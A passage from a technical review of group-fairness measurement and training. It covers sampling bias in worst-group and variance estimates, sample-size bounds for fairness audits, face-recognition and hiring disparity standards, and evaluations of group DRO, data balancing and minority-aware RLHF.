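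One way to remove the upward bias is to split the sample, use the first half to find the worst-served group, and measure that group's error rate on the second half. But if the group chosen from the first half is not the worst-served one, the estimate will tend to be too low. The method that Li and colleagues use for unrecorded groups has the same weakness.

Another remedy is a margin of error that holds for every group at once. With k groups of n people each, a standard inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that every measured rate is within

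√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one. The same margin then applies to the worst-group error and the tail average. For five groups of 1,000 people and 95% confidence, it is 5.1 points. For 2,520 groups of 1,000 people, it is 7.6 points. The number of groups hardly affects the margin, but the auditor now needs 2.5 million people instead of 5,000.

### Correcting measures of spread

The six measures of spread that Lum and colleagues examined all have this upward bias. In one simulation, they divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A model's performance can therefore seem to vary more across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the true variation is the same. A developer who believes the figures might add a fairness constraint that lowers accuracy for everyone without fixing anything. Leaving out the small groups would reduce the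 noise but also exclude people who may already be marginalised.

For the variance, the bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' rates

Suppose a model is right for exactly 80% of people in each of 100 groups, and the auditor tests 50 people per group. The true variance in accuracy across groups is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess and replace any negative result with zero. They trace the correction to William Cochran's work in 1954.

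Confidence intervals need a further correction. Auditors often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the original data and recalculating the measure each time. The original data already contain sampling error, and the redrawing adds a second round of it. For a group of n people with a measured rate of y, the amount to subtract is therefore almost twice as large:

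2y(1 − y)/n − y(1 − y)/n²

Lum and colleagues tested this "double-corrected" estimator on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance, in per cent of 1,000 simulations:

| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Equal | Unequal | 0 | 0 | 99.3 |
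| Unequal | Equal | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

Without the correction, the intervals never included the right answer when the groups were truly equal.

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult income dataset, with 87.3% test accuracy. The oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The actual rates may still differ, but the test set is too small to tell.

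This method corrects only the variance. The maximum has no equally simple correction formula, because its bias depends on how close the other groups' values are to the highest one.

### The cost of testing for a max-gap

Monteiro Paes and colleagues study an easier task than estimating a measure. Their auditor only has to decide whether the measure is zero or at least ε. With |G| groups of equal weight, they prove that any such test of the max-gap (for them, the largest distance from the average) on randomly sampled people needs a sample on the order of

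|G| / ε²

In the hardest case, a single group differs and all the others are equal. Only members of that group help the auditor detect the difference. The auditor needs about 1/ε² such members, but they make up only 1/|G| of the sample.

Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce about a million groups (2²⁰). For ε = 0.1 (a gap of 10 percentage points), the formula gives 105 million people. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but the exact inequality behind it shows that an auditor who accepts a 1% chance of a wrong answer needs at least 34 million people.

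### A test that counts pairs

Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore test the CVaR of gaps instead, which averages the largest distances from the average error rather than the highest error rates. Their test has four steps:

1. For each group with at least two people in the sample, find the share of pairs in which the model is wrong about both people. Take the weighted sum of these shares, scaled up to allow for groups with fewer than two people.
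2. Estimate the average error across groups, and square it.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The result estimates the weighted variance of the groups' error rates.
4. If the result is at least (1 − α)ε²/2, conclude that the CVaR of gaps is at least ε. Otherwise, conclude that it is zero.

Here 1 − α is the tail share, τ. Using pairs in the first step avoids the bias that Lum and colleagues had to subtract. The square of a noisy estimate of a group's error rate is too high on average, but the chance that the model is wrong about both of two randomly chosen members of the group is exactly the square of the group's true error rate.

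The weighted variance is always at least τ times the square of the CVaR of gaps. For model A at τ = 0.4, the variance is 40.4 squared points, which is more than 0.4 × 8² = 25.6. So if the CVaR of gaps is at least ε, the variance is at least τε². If all the groups have equal rates, the variance is zero. The threshold is halfway between zero and τε².

Counting pairs of people from the same group reduces the data an audit needs, for the same reason that a room of 23 people will probably contain two with the same birthday. A sample of n people from |G| equally likely groups contains about n²/(2|G|) such pairs, so they start to appear once n is near the square root of |G|. For a million groups, that is about 1,000 people. This sample is far too small to measure any one group's error rate, but with a larger sample, an auditor can use all the pairs together to test whether error rates vary across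 groups.

### How many people the test needs

If the auditor samples people from group g with probability v_g, the test needs a sample on the order of

√(Σ w_g²/v_g²) / (ε²τ) + (Σ w_g²/v_g) / (ε⁴τ²)

where w_g is the group's weight. With equal weights and equal sampling, this becomes √|G|/(ε²τ) + 1/(ε⁴τ²). For 20 yes-or-no attributes, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.25, the two terms are 409,600 and 160,000. The total is about 570,000 people, compared with 105 million for the max-gap, with constants omitted from both figures.

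When the weights are unequal, the auditor can reduce the first term by sampling each group in proportion to w_g^(2/3). A group with eight times the weight of another supplies only four times as many people, so small groups are over-represented in the sample. The numerator of the first term becomes (Σ w_g^(2/3))^(3/2), which is √|G| when the weights are equal and smaller otherwise.

An auditor who can choose which groups to sample needs even fewer people. The second method picks groups at random, favoring those with larger weights, and tests two people from each. The sample size is on the order of 1/(ε⁴τ²), or 160,000 in the example, however many groups there are. The proof requires every group's weight to be below a small multiple of ε⁴, so it covers only cases with very many groups. The auditor must also be able to find two members of any group, which may be possible in a large database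 of past decisions but not when recruiting volunteers with a particular combination of 20 attributes.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, with equal weights and random sampling, no test of the CVaR of gaps can succeed with fewer people than the order of

(1 − τ)² √|G| / (√τ ε²)

The paper's test therefore has the best possible dependence on the number of groups. Its dependence on τ is worse than this limit, so a better test for narrow tails may exist.

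The 570,000 figure omits constants, so it shows how the requirement scales but isn't a sample size that guarantees a reliable audit. If the unknown constant in the paper's bound on the chance of error is one, reducing that chance to 1% takes about 17 million people. That is still below the 34 million minimum for the max-gap, but by a factor of two instead of nearly two hundred. According to the paper, taking the median of several estimates would make the requirement grow more slowly as the permitted chance of error falls.

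They also overstate what an auditor can do with 50,000 people. For ε = 0.1, they calculate that with more than about 200,000 groups, no max-gap test can get its chance of error below 45%, barely better than a coin toss. This rules out auditing 18 yes-or-no attributes. They then say that a CVaR test at τ = 0.1 can handle 25 attributes, but that figure comes from a limit on what any test could achieve, which can only show that a test must fail. Their formula for a sufficient sample size gives 6.8 million people in this case, again without constants.

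### Simulations

The simulations used ten yes-or-no attributes, which give 1,024 groups. The model answered "yes" 5% of the time in a randomly chosen fifth of the groups and 50% of the time in the rest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues varied how evenly the weight was spread and compared their test with a simple max-gap test, which checks whether any group's measured rate is far from the overall rate.

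With 512 people and very uneven group weights, sampling by the two-thirds power of the weights worked well. Its false alarm rate was below 10% whenever the test missed more than 20% of real disparities. Choosing groups and testing two people from each did no better than the other sampling methods here, probably because one group had 60% of the weight and the proof for that method requires small weights.

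With equal weights, the result was the opposite. Choosing groups gave almost perfect results with only 100 people, while random sampling did about as well as the max-gap test. The paper also reports that every version of the CVaR test clearly beat the max-gap test with 300 people, which is hard to reconcile with the random-sampling result.

The comparison favours the CVaR test because a 45-point difference between groups is very large and the max-gap test is a weak baseline. With 512 people spread evenly over 1,024 groups, about three-quarters of the groups in the sample contain only one person, so their measured rates are either 0% or 100%. The largest measured gap is then about the same whether or not the groups really differ.

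### What a result means

The test separates exactly equal rates from a CVaR of gaps of at least ε, and gives no guarantee for anything in between. Suppose half the groups have an error rate of 6% and the other half 14%. Every group is 4 points from the average, so the CVaR of gaps is 4 points and the variance is 16 squared points. With τ = 0.25 and ε = 10 points, the variance threshold is 12.5 squared points, so with enough data the test would wrongly report a CVaR of gaps of at least 10 points. Real groups seldom have exactly equal rates, so the estimated variance, reported with a margin of error, would often be more useful than the test result.

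The test also doesn't identify which groups are responsible. Like the CVaR of gaps, it reacts to unusually low error rates as well as high ones.

An audit can miss a small group entirely. Among a million equally weighted groups, one whose error rate is 50 points above the average adds about 0.0025 squared points to the variance. Reaching the threshold of 12.5 would take about 5,000 such groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss rare groups, and they recommend using the narrowest tail that the auditor's data can support.

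### Weighting each gap by the group's size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, also give less weight to small groups, but their audit names a group when it finds a problem. For false positives, their condition is that every group must satisfy

(share of the population in the group with a true "no") × (distance between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

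If γ is 0.005, a group whose true "no" cases make up 5% of the population can have a rate up to 10 percentage points above or below the overall rate. If those cases make up 1%, the limit is 50 points, and below 0.5% no gap is large enough to count as a violation.

In return, the audit needs much less data. Estimating this product to within ε for all 2ᵈ combinations of d attributes takes a sample on the order of d/ε². For 20 attributes and ε = 0.005, that is 800,000 people, ignoring constant factors, and adding a twenty-first attribute raises it by 5%. This result concerns gaps multiplied by group size, so it doesn't establish that |G|/ε² people are enough to estimate an ordinary max-gap, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite it as proof of that.

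Kearns and colleagues have the auditor fix a class of groups in advance, such as all combinations of the recorded attributes. If the audit covered every conceivable group, any imperfect model would fail, because the people it gets wrong are themselves a group with an error rate of 100%.

Checking a huge class of groups one at a time would take too long, so the auditor turns the audit into a prediction problem. The auditor takes the people whose true label is "no" and trains a second model to predict the audited model's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the second model does sufficiently better than always guessing the more common decision, then either the people it labels "yes" or the rest form a group with an unusual false positive rate. The auditor doesn't need to know what other information the audited model uses.

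Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can solve this prediction problem for all possible data, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. Kearns and colleagues use ordinary regression as a practical substitute. On the Communities and Crime data, with 18 protected attributes, it helped them train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of groups. But an audit that relies on such a substitute can miss violations.

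The two audits can give different results. A disparity scattered over thousands of tiny groups could raise the variance enough for the CVaR test to detect it, while each group is too small to violate the condition that Kearns and colleagues set. Their audit would find the disparity only if a larger group in the class covered many of the affected people. But their audit is more useful when someone has to act on the result, because it identifies whose cases to look at.

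### Face recognition standards

The main official measures of group differences in face recognition and hiring don't include a tail average. Most compare the highest or lowest rate with another figure.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' face recognition algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics* page reports false match rates for 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. For each algorithm, the page gives the highest and lowest group rates and several draft summary measures, including the highest rate divided by the lowest, by the ordinary mean and by the geometric mean (the k-th root of the product of k rates). It also gives a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics. NIST last updated the tables in March 2025.

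Applied to the four models, the main measures are:

| Model | Highest rate | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ mean | Highest ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 18% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| C | 19% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 19% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

C ranks first and A last on all three ratios, as on the gap measures. But NIST also publishes the highest rate, so a buyer can apply the worst-group criterion directly.

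NIST's preferred measure in a 2022 draft report was the ratio to the geometric mean, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for missed matches, but scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. The draft also said that a summary measure shouldn't make an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another look worse than one that is less accurate for both. This is a form of the levelling-down problem, and ratios are prone to it. The ratio is also undefined if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero.

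Ratios based on the maximum are also biased upward. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. If all 50 groups had that rate and NIST made a million independent comparisons in each, the groups would average about 30 false matches, but the highest count would be about 40% above that.

The international standard for this kind of test, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), is similar. It uses differences and ratios for two groups, and either the Gini coefficient or the highest rate relative to the geometric mean for more than two. Testers must plan their sample sizes in advance and state the differences they are looking for. The standard doesn't set a limit on acceptable differences, but regulators and buyers can. It remains in force, although ISO/IEC has marked it for revision, and DIN,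 the German standards body, lists a revision project that began in January 2025.

### Hiring rules in the United States

The best-known American test compares selection rates instead of errors. Under the four-fifths rule, part of the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If an employer hires 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio is 75%, so the employer fails the test. The employer could raise the ratio to just over 80% by hiring only 56% from the first group and no more from the second, so the rule allows levelling down.

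The result also depends on whether the audit compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. If a screening tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 92%, well above the limit, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies similar ratios to automated hiring tools. Employers who use such a tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, and auditors may leave groups with less than 2% of the data out of the ratio calculations. Dropping the smallest groups reduces the noise from small samples, but it is the practice that Lum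 and colleagues warn about. The published rates also can't show whether the tool makes more mistakes for some groups, because they don't include who was qualified.

The federal guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against workplace discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission by the EEOC wouldn't change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

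It also would not end employers' liability for disparate impact, which arises when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact. That liability is in question, however, because the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a disparate impact case that could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority* newsletter.

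## Does training on these criteria help the worst-off groups?

A criterion that works well for choosing between trained models can still be a poor training objective. Training on the worst-group loss is worthwhile only if it lowers that group's error on new data and a simpler method wouldn't do the same.

### Group DRO for neural networks

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained large networks on the worst-group loss. Their method, group DRO, keeps a weight for each group. In every step, the algorithm does the following:

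1. Take a training example from some group and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

This method resembles the game between regulator and learner that Diana and colleagues use, but each round makes one small adjustment instead of retraining the model. It adds less than 5% to ordinary training time.

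Sagawa and colleagues tested training on the worst-case criterion on three tasks with misleading clues. In Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, a network must tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds appear over water, so the network can do well on average by using the background. The four groups combine the type of bird with the background, and the smallest, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the network classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the misleading clue is the presence of words such as "never".

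The table shows worst-group accuracy on new data, which is 100% minus the worst-group error.

| Training settings | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Stopping early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

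With standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. The networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so group DRO, like a parity constraint on a large image network, had almost nothing to correct. (Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, although their own figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds.)

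To fix this, they kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They either raised the usual penalty on large parameters, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, or stopped training after a few passes through the data. When a network can't fit every example, ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on the small groups, while group DRO preserves it.

The strong settings made ordinary training worse, so it is fairer to compare each method at its best. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is still higher by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. With early stopping, its average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than that of ordinary training with standard settings.

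Accuracy drops more between training and new data for small groups than for large ones. On Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. A further change accounts for this by adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, so that the algorithm gives small groups more weight. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

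### Balancing the data instead

A simpler method is balanced sampling, which shows the network examples from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO after a wider search for good settings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with balanced sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Balanced sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain on both datasets. On MultiNLI, balanced sampling was slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO was 11 points better.

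In theory, fixed weights can't always replace group DRO. Some fixed weighting of the group losses is guaranteed to lead to the minimax model only when the losses are convex. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6 but every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked how much this matters in practice. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data (data set aside for making such choices). Besides balanced sampling, they tested the cruder method of discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest. CivilComments, the fourth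 dataset, contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

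Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for discarding data. On CelebA, discarding data leaves only 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set, yet the result is within the margin of error of group DRO's. A pass through the reduced data takes 5 minutes instead of 39. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation, proving that balancing can lower the worst-group error of a linear classifier when the data contain enough extreme values.

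Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its misleading clue is mild. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training examples, so a network has to learn other clues anyway. Balancing discards most of the data to remove a minor problem, while group DRO can adjust the weights to fit the losses.

Idrissi and colleagues got better results from ordinary training than Sagawa and colleagues did, by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. Their wider search over training settings, including batch size, probably explains some of the difference. But that search depended on group labels. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

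### More datasets and newer methods

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. In their main comparison, no method had labels for attributes such as sex or background, so group DRO could use only the predicted classes as groups. Worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.5% for group DRO and 64.3% for sampling the classes equally. More than half of group DRO's gain over ordinary training came from one set of chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. The average gain on the other 11 datasets was 2 points.

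The best methods averaged about 66%. They train a network in the ordinary way and then retrain only its last layer on balanced data. This suggests that ordinary training often learns the right features but combines them badly.

The gains depended on what made a group hard to serve. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with misleading clues and by 11.9 on those with rare classes. It made no difference where the main problem was a rare attribute, and it lowered accuracy slightly where the test data contained attributes missing from the training data. A demographic group with little data most resembles the rare-attribute case, so the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are a poor guide to the gains for such a group.

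Yang and colleagues also found a way to choose a model without attribute labels. Picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class gave worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15 points below when picking by overall accuracy. This works well when a group's problems show up as errors on one class, but it can't detect that a model makes more mistakes for women than for men if its accuracy on every class looks acceptable. They also warn that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the share of correct predictions for the class where that share is lowest.

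Group DRO is still a common baseline, for instance in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Some newer methods do better on the standard image tests. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its own method had the highest worst-group accuracy of those compared on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets, although the comparison was not independent and used group labels to choose every model.

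When training data is scarce, group DRO can still work better than the newer method of retraining the last layer. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most training sets had only 800 examples, and group DRO generally corrected models more effectively than last-layer retraining, though it lowered accuracy for the majority groups on one dataset.

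The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA for ordinary training. Four years earlier, Idrissi and colleagues had reached 85.5% and 79.7% by carefully tuning ordinary training.

### Training on the tail average

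Yang and colleagues tested a method that minimises the individual tail average. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 57.8%, about 2 points below ordinary training and 7 below group DRO. It beat ordinary training on five of the 12 datasets, including Waterbirds by 6 points, but was 18 points worse on MultiNLI and 15 worse at predicting deaths from clinical notes. The comparison with group DRO isn't entirely fair, because group DRO used at least the class labels. But the result fits the earlier argument that the people with the highest losses needn't belong to the worst-served group.

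Neither Idrissi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested the tail average over groups as a training objective, so their benchmarks don't show whether training on several badly served groups works better than training on the single worst one.

Conditional value at risk is also difficult to use with large networks, because its training formula includes the term max(average loss in group g − ρ, 0), and the small batches used in training give only a noisy estimate of each group's average loss. Suppose a group's true average loss is 0.5, exactly at the threshold ρ, and batches put it at 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. The term should be zero, but its average over batches is 0.1. Sagawa and colleagues rejected this formula for group DRO because its gradient is difficult to estimate. A developer could avoid the problem by using the dual form and updating the capped group weights gradually.

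### Patient records

Most of the groups in these benchmarks are combinations such as blond men or water birds on land. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies patients grouped by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, groupings that matter more for fairness. It uses the records of 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions, and two other databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients, to predict deaths in intensive care.

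The study compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing settings based on the worst group's results, and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these improved on ordinary training for any group. In predicting deaths at Stanford, group DRO's only improvement was to lower calibration error, the average distance between predicted and actual risk, by 0.0037 from 0.0068 for patients aged 75 to 90. Balanced sampling achieved a similar reduction for Black patients. With so many comparisons, a few improvements of this size could be due to chance. When the groups were age bands, group DRO made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

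One reason may be that the worst-group loss was a poor measure of which group the model served worst. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A forecast that used only these two rates would have a log-loss of 0.17 for the older patients and 0.04 for the younger ones. The older group's loss is higher mainly because deaths are more common in it, and it would be higher even if the model served both groups equally well. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline from each group's loss, an adjustment similar to excess error. Of the five versions of group DRO, this one harmed performance the least across age groups, but it still didn't beat ordinary training.

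The researchers recommend collecting more data on badly served groups, or recording information that makes their outcomes easier to predict. They acknowledge that they mostly used flexible models and large datasets, and defined groups by one attribute at a time. Group DRO might help more with simpler models, smaller datasets or very unequal groups.

### When ordinary training already serves every group

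Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, offer a theoretical explanation for results like these. They assume that the groups don't overlap, and that two conditions hold:

- The model can work out each person's group from the features, for instance because group membership is one of them.
- The class of models is flexible enough to combine any two of its members, using one for people in a given group and the other for everyone else.

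Under these conditions, ordinary training gives every group the lowest error rate that any model in the class can achieve for it. Suppose ordinary training returns a model f with the lowest average error in the class, but another model in the class, f′, has a lower error rate for group g. The two conditions guarantee that the class also contains a model that uses f′ for group g and f for everyone else. This combined model has a lower error rate than f in group g and the same rate in every other group, so its average error is also lower, which contradicts the choice of f.

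No other model can then have a lower worst-group error or tail average. In the four-model example, the available models under the second condition would also include the combination of A, D and B that gives each group its lowest available error rate. Ordinary training would choose this combination, and no minimax or tail-average method could improve on it. The criteria rank models A to D differently only because none of the four can treat each group separately.

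The conditions fail for simple models, such as a linear classifier that can't use different rules for different groups. They can also fail when the law or missing records keep group membership out of the features. Singh and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, that ordinary training is optimal for part of a group if some model in the class can identify that part without including any outsiders. Ordinary training is also optimal for every group if group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the features are known, and the model predicts as well as those features allow.

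Groups that depend on the true label are another exception. To tell whether someone in a new photograph belongs to the group of blond men, you must first recognise blond hair, which is the task itself. This helps explain why group DRO did so well on CelebA and so poorly on patient records. Singh and colleagues note that Martinez and colleagues' minimax method also had a clear advantage only on datasets whose groups depended on the label.

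The theorem is about training error, so it can't guarantee good results on new data, especially for a network that memorises its training set.

Singh and colleagues tested five types of model on 36 combinations of dataset and grouping, including Adult, COMPAS and the drug survey. They included group membership among the features and used Diana and colleagues' algorithm for minimax training. On held-out data, they ruled out an average gain in worst-group accuracy of more than one percentage point from minimax training over ordinary training. This held for all five types, including logistic regression, which is too simple for the theorem to apply. For log-loss, they could confirm a similar result for only three of the five.

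The experiments couldn't show that the accuracies of ordinary and minimax training were within a point of each other in both directions, probably because minimax training sometimes did worse. Neural networks trained with minimax had unusually low accuracy, which the paper attributes partly to the difficulty of the optimisation. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary training is a strong baseline, but it may have done well partly because the minimax algorithm failed to find the true minimum.

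### Language models for users who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to people's preferences. People choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If two groups want different things, a single reward model learns an average of their preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies.

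*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how group size affects a reward model's accuracy, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with conflicting preferences. When the groups were equally large, the reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it correctly predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

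Their alternative trains a separate reward model for each group. It doesn't need group labels, because it assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. It then trains the language model in small steps, each meant to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

They tested this on Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, using three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 also judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, in per cent, according to the preferences of the second group in each pair:

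| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, second group outnumbered ten to one | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.0 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0 | 56.0 | 55.6 |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise the contrast with the first row, but their own method, MaxMin-RLHF, appears to have used equal numbers of users from both groups. That makes the second row the fairer comparison, and the gains over it are 8, 2 and 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points if every prompt counts once. As with images, balancing the data may account for much of the benefit. The first group in each pair also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF than with one reward model and equal groups, so the minority's gain did not visibly harm the other group.

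In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when helping one group means harming another.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the group DRO update to methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random.

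On average over five runs, the robust method had a lower worst-group loss than the standard version, ranked more pairs correctly for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The two countries that needed the most extra weight, apparently Egypt and Japan, had more questions than India or China, so balancing the data by size would not have singled them out. In simulations with two equally large groups that differed in difficulty, weighting by group size had no effect, while the robust method lowered the worst-group loss.

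The survey experiment measures how well a model reproduces the majority opinion in each country. It doesn't measure whether people there find the model more useful, and it leaves out the views of people who disagree with the majority. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

They also include the user's group in the prompt, which satisfies the first condition of Singh and colleagues' theorem. A flexible enough model could then learn the best answers for every country through ordinary training, so the gains may reflect the limits of a small model and a short training run. The problem is harder for MaxMin-RLHF, because its language model isn't given the user's group and has to write one response for everyone. If the groups' preferences conflict, more data or a larger model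 can't remove the trade-off, and the developer has to decide whose preferences count for more.
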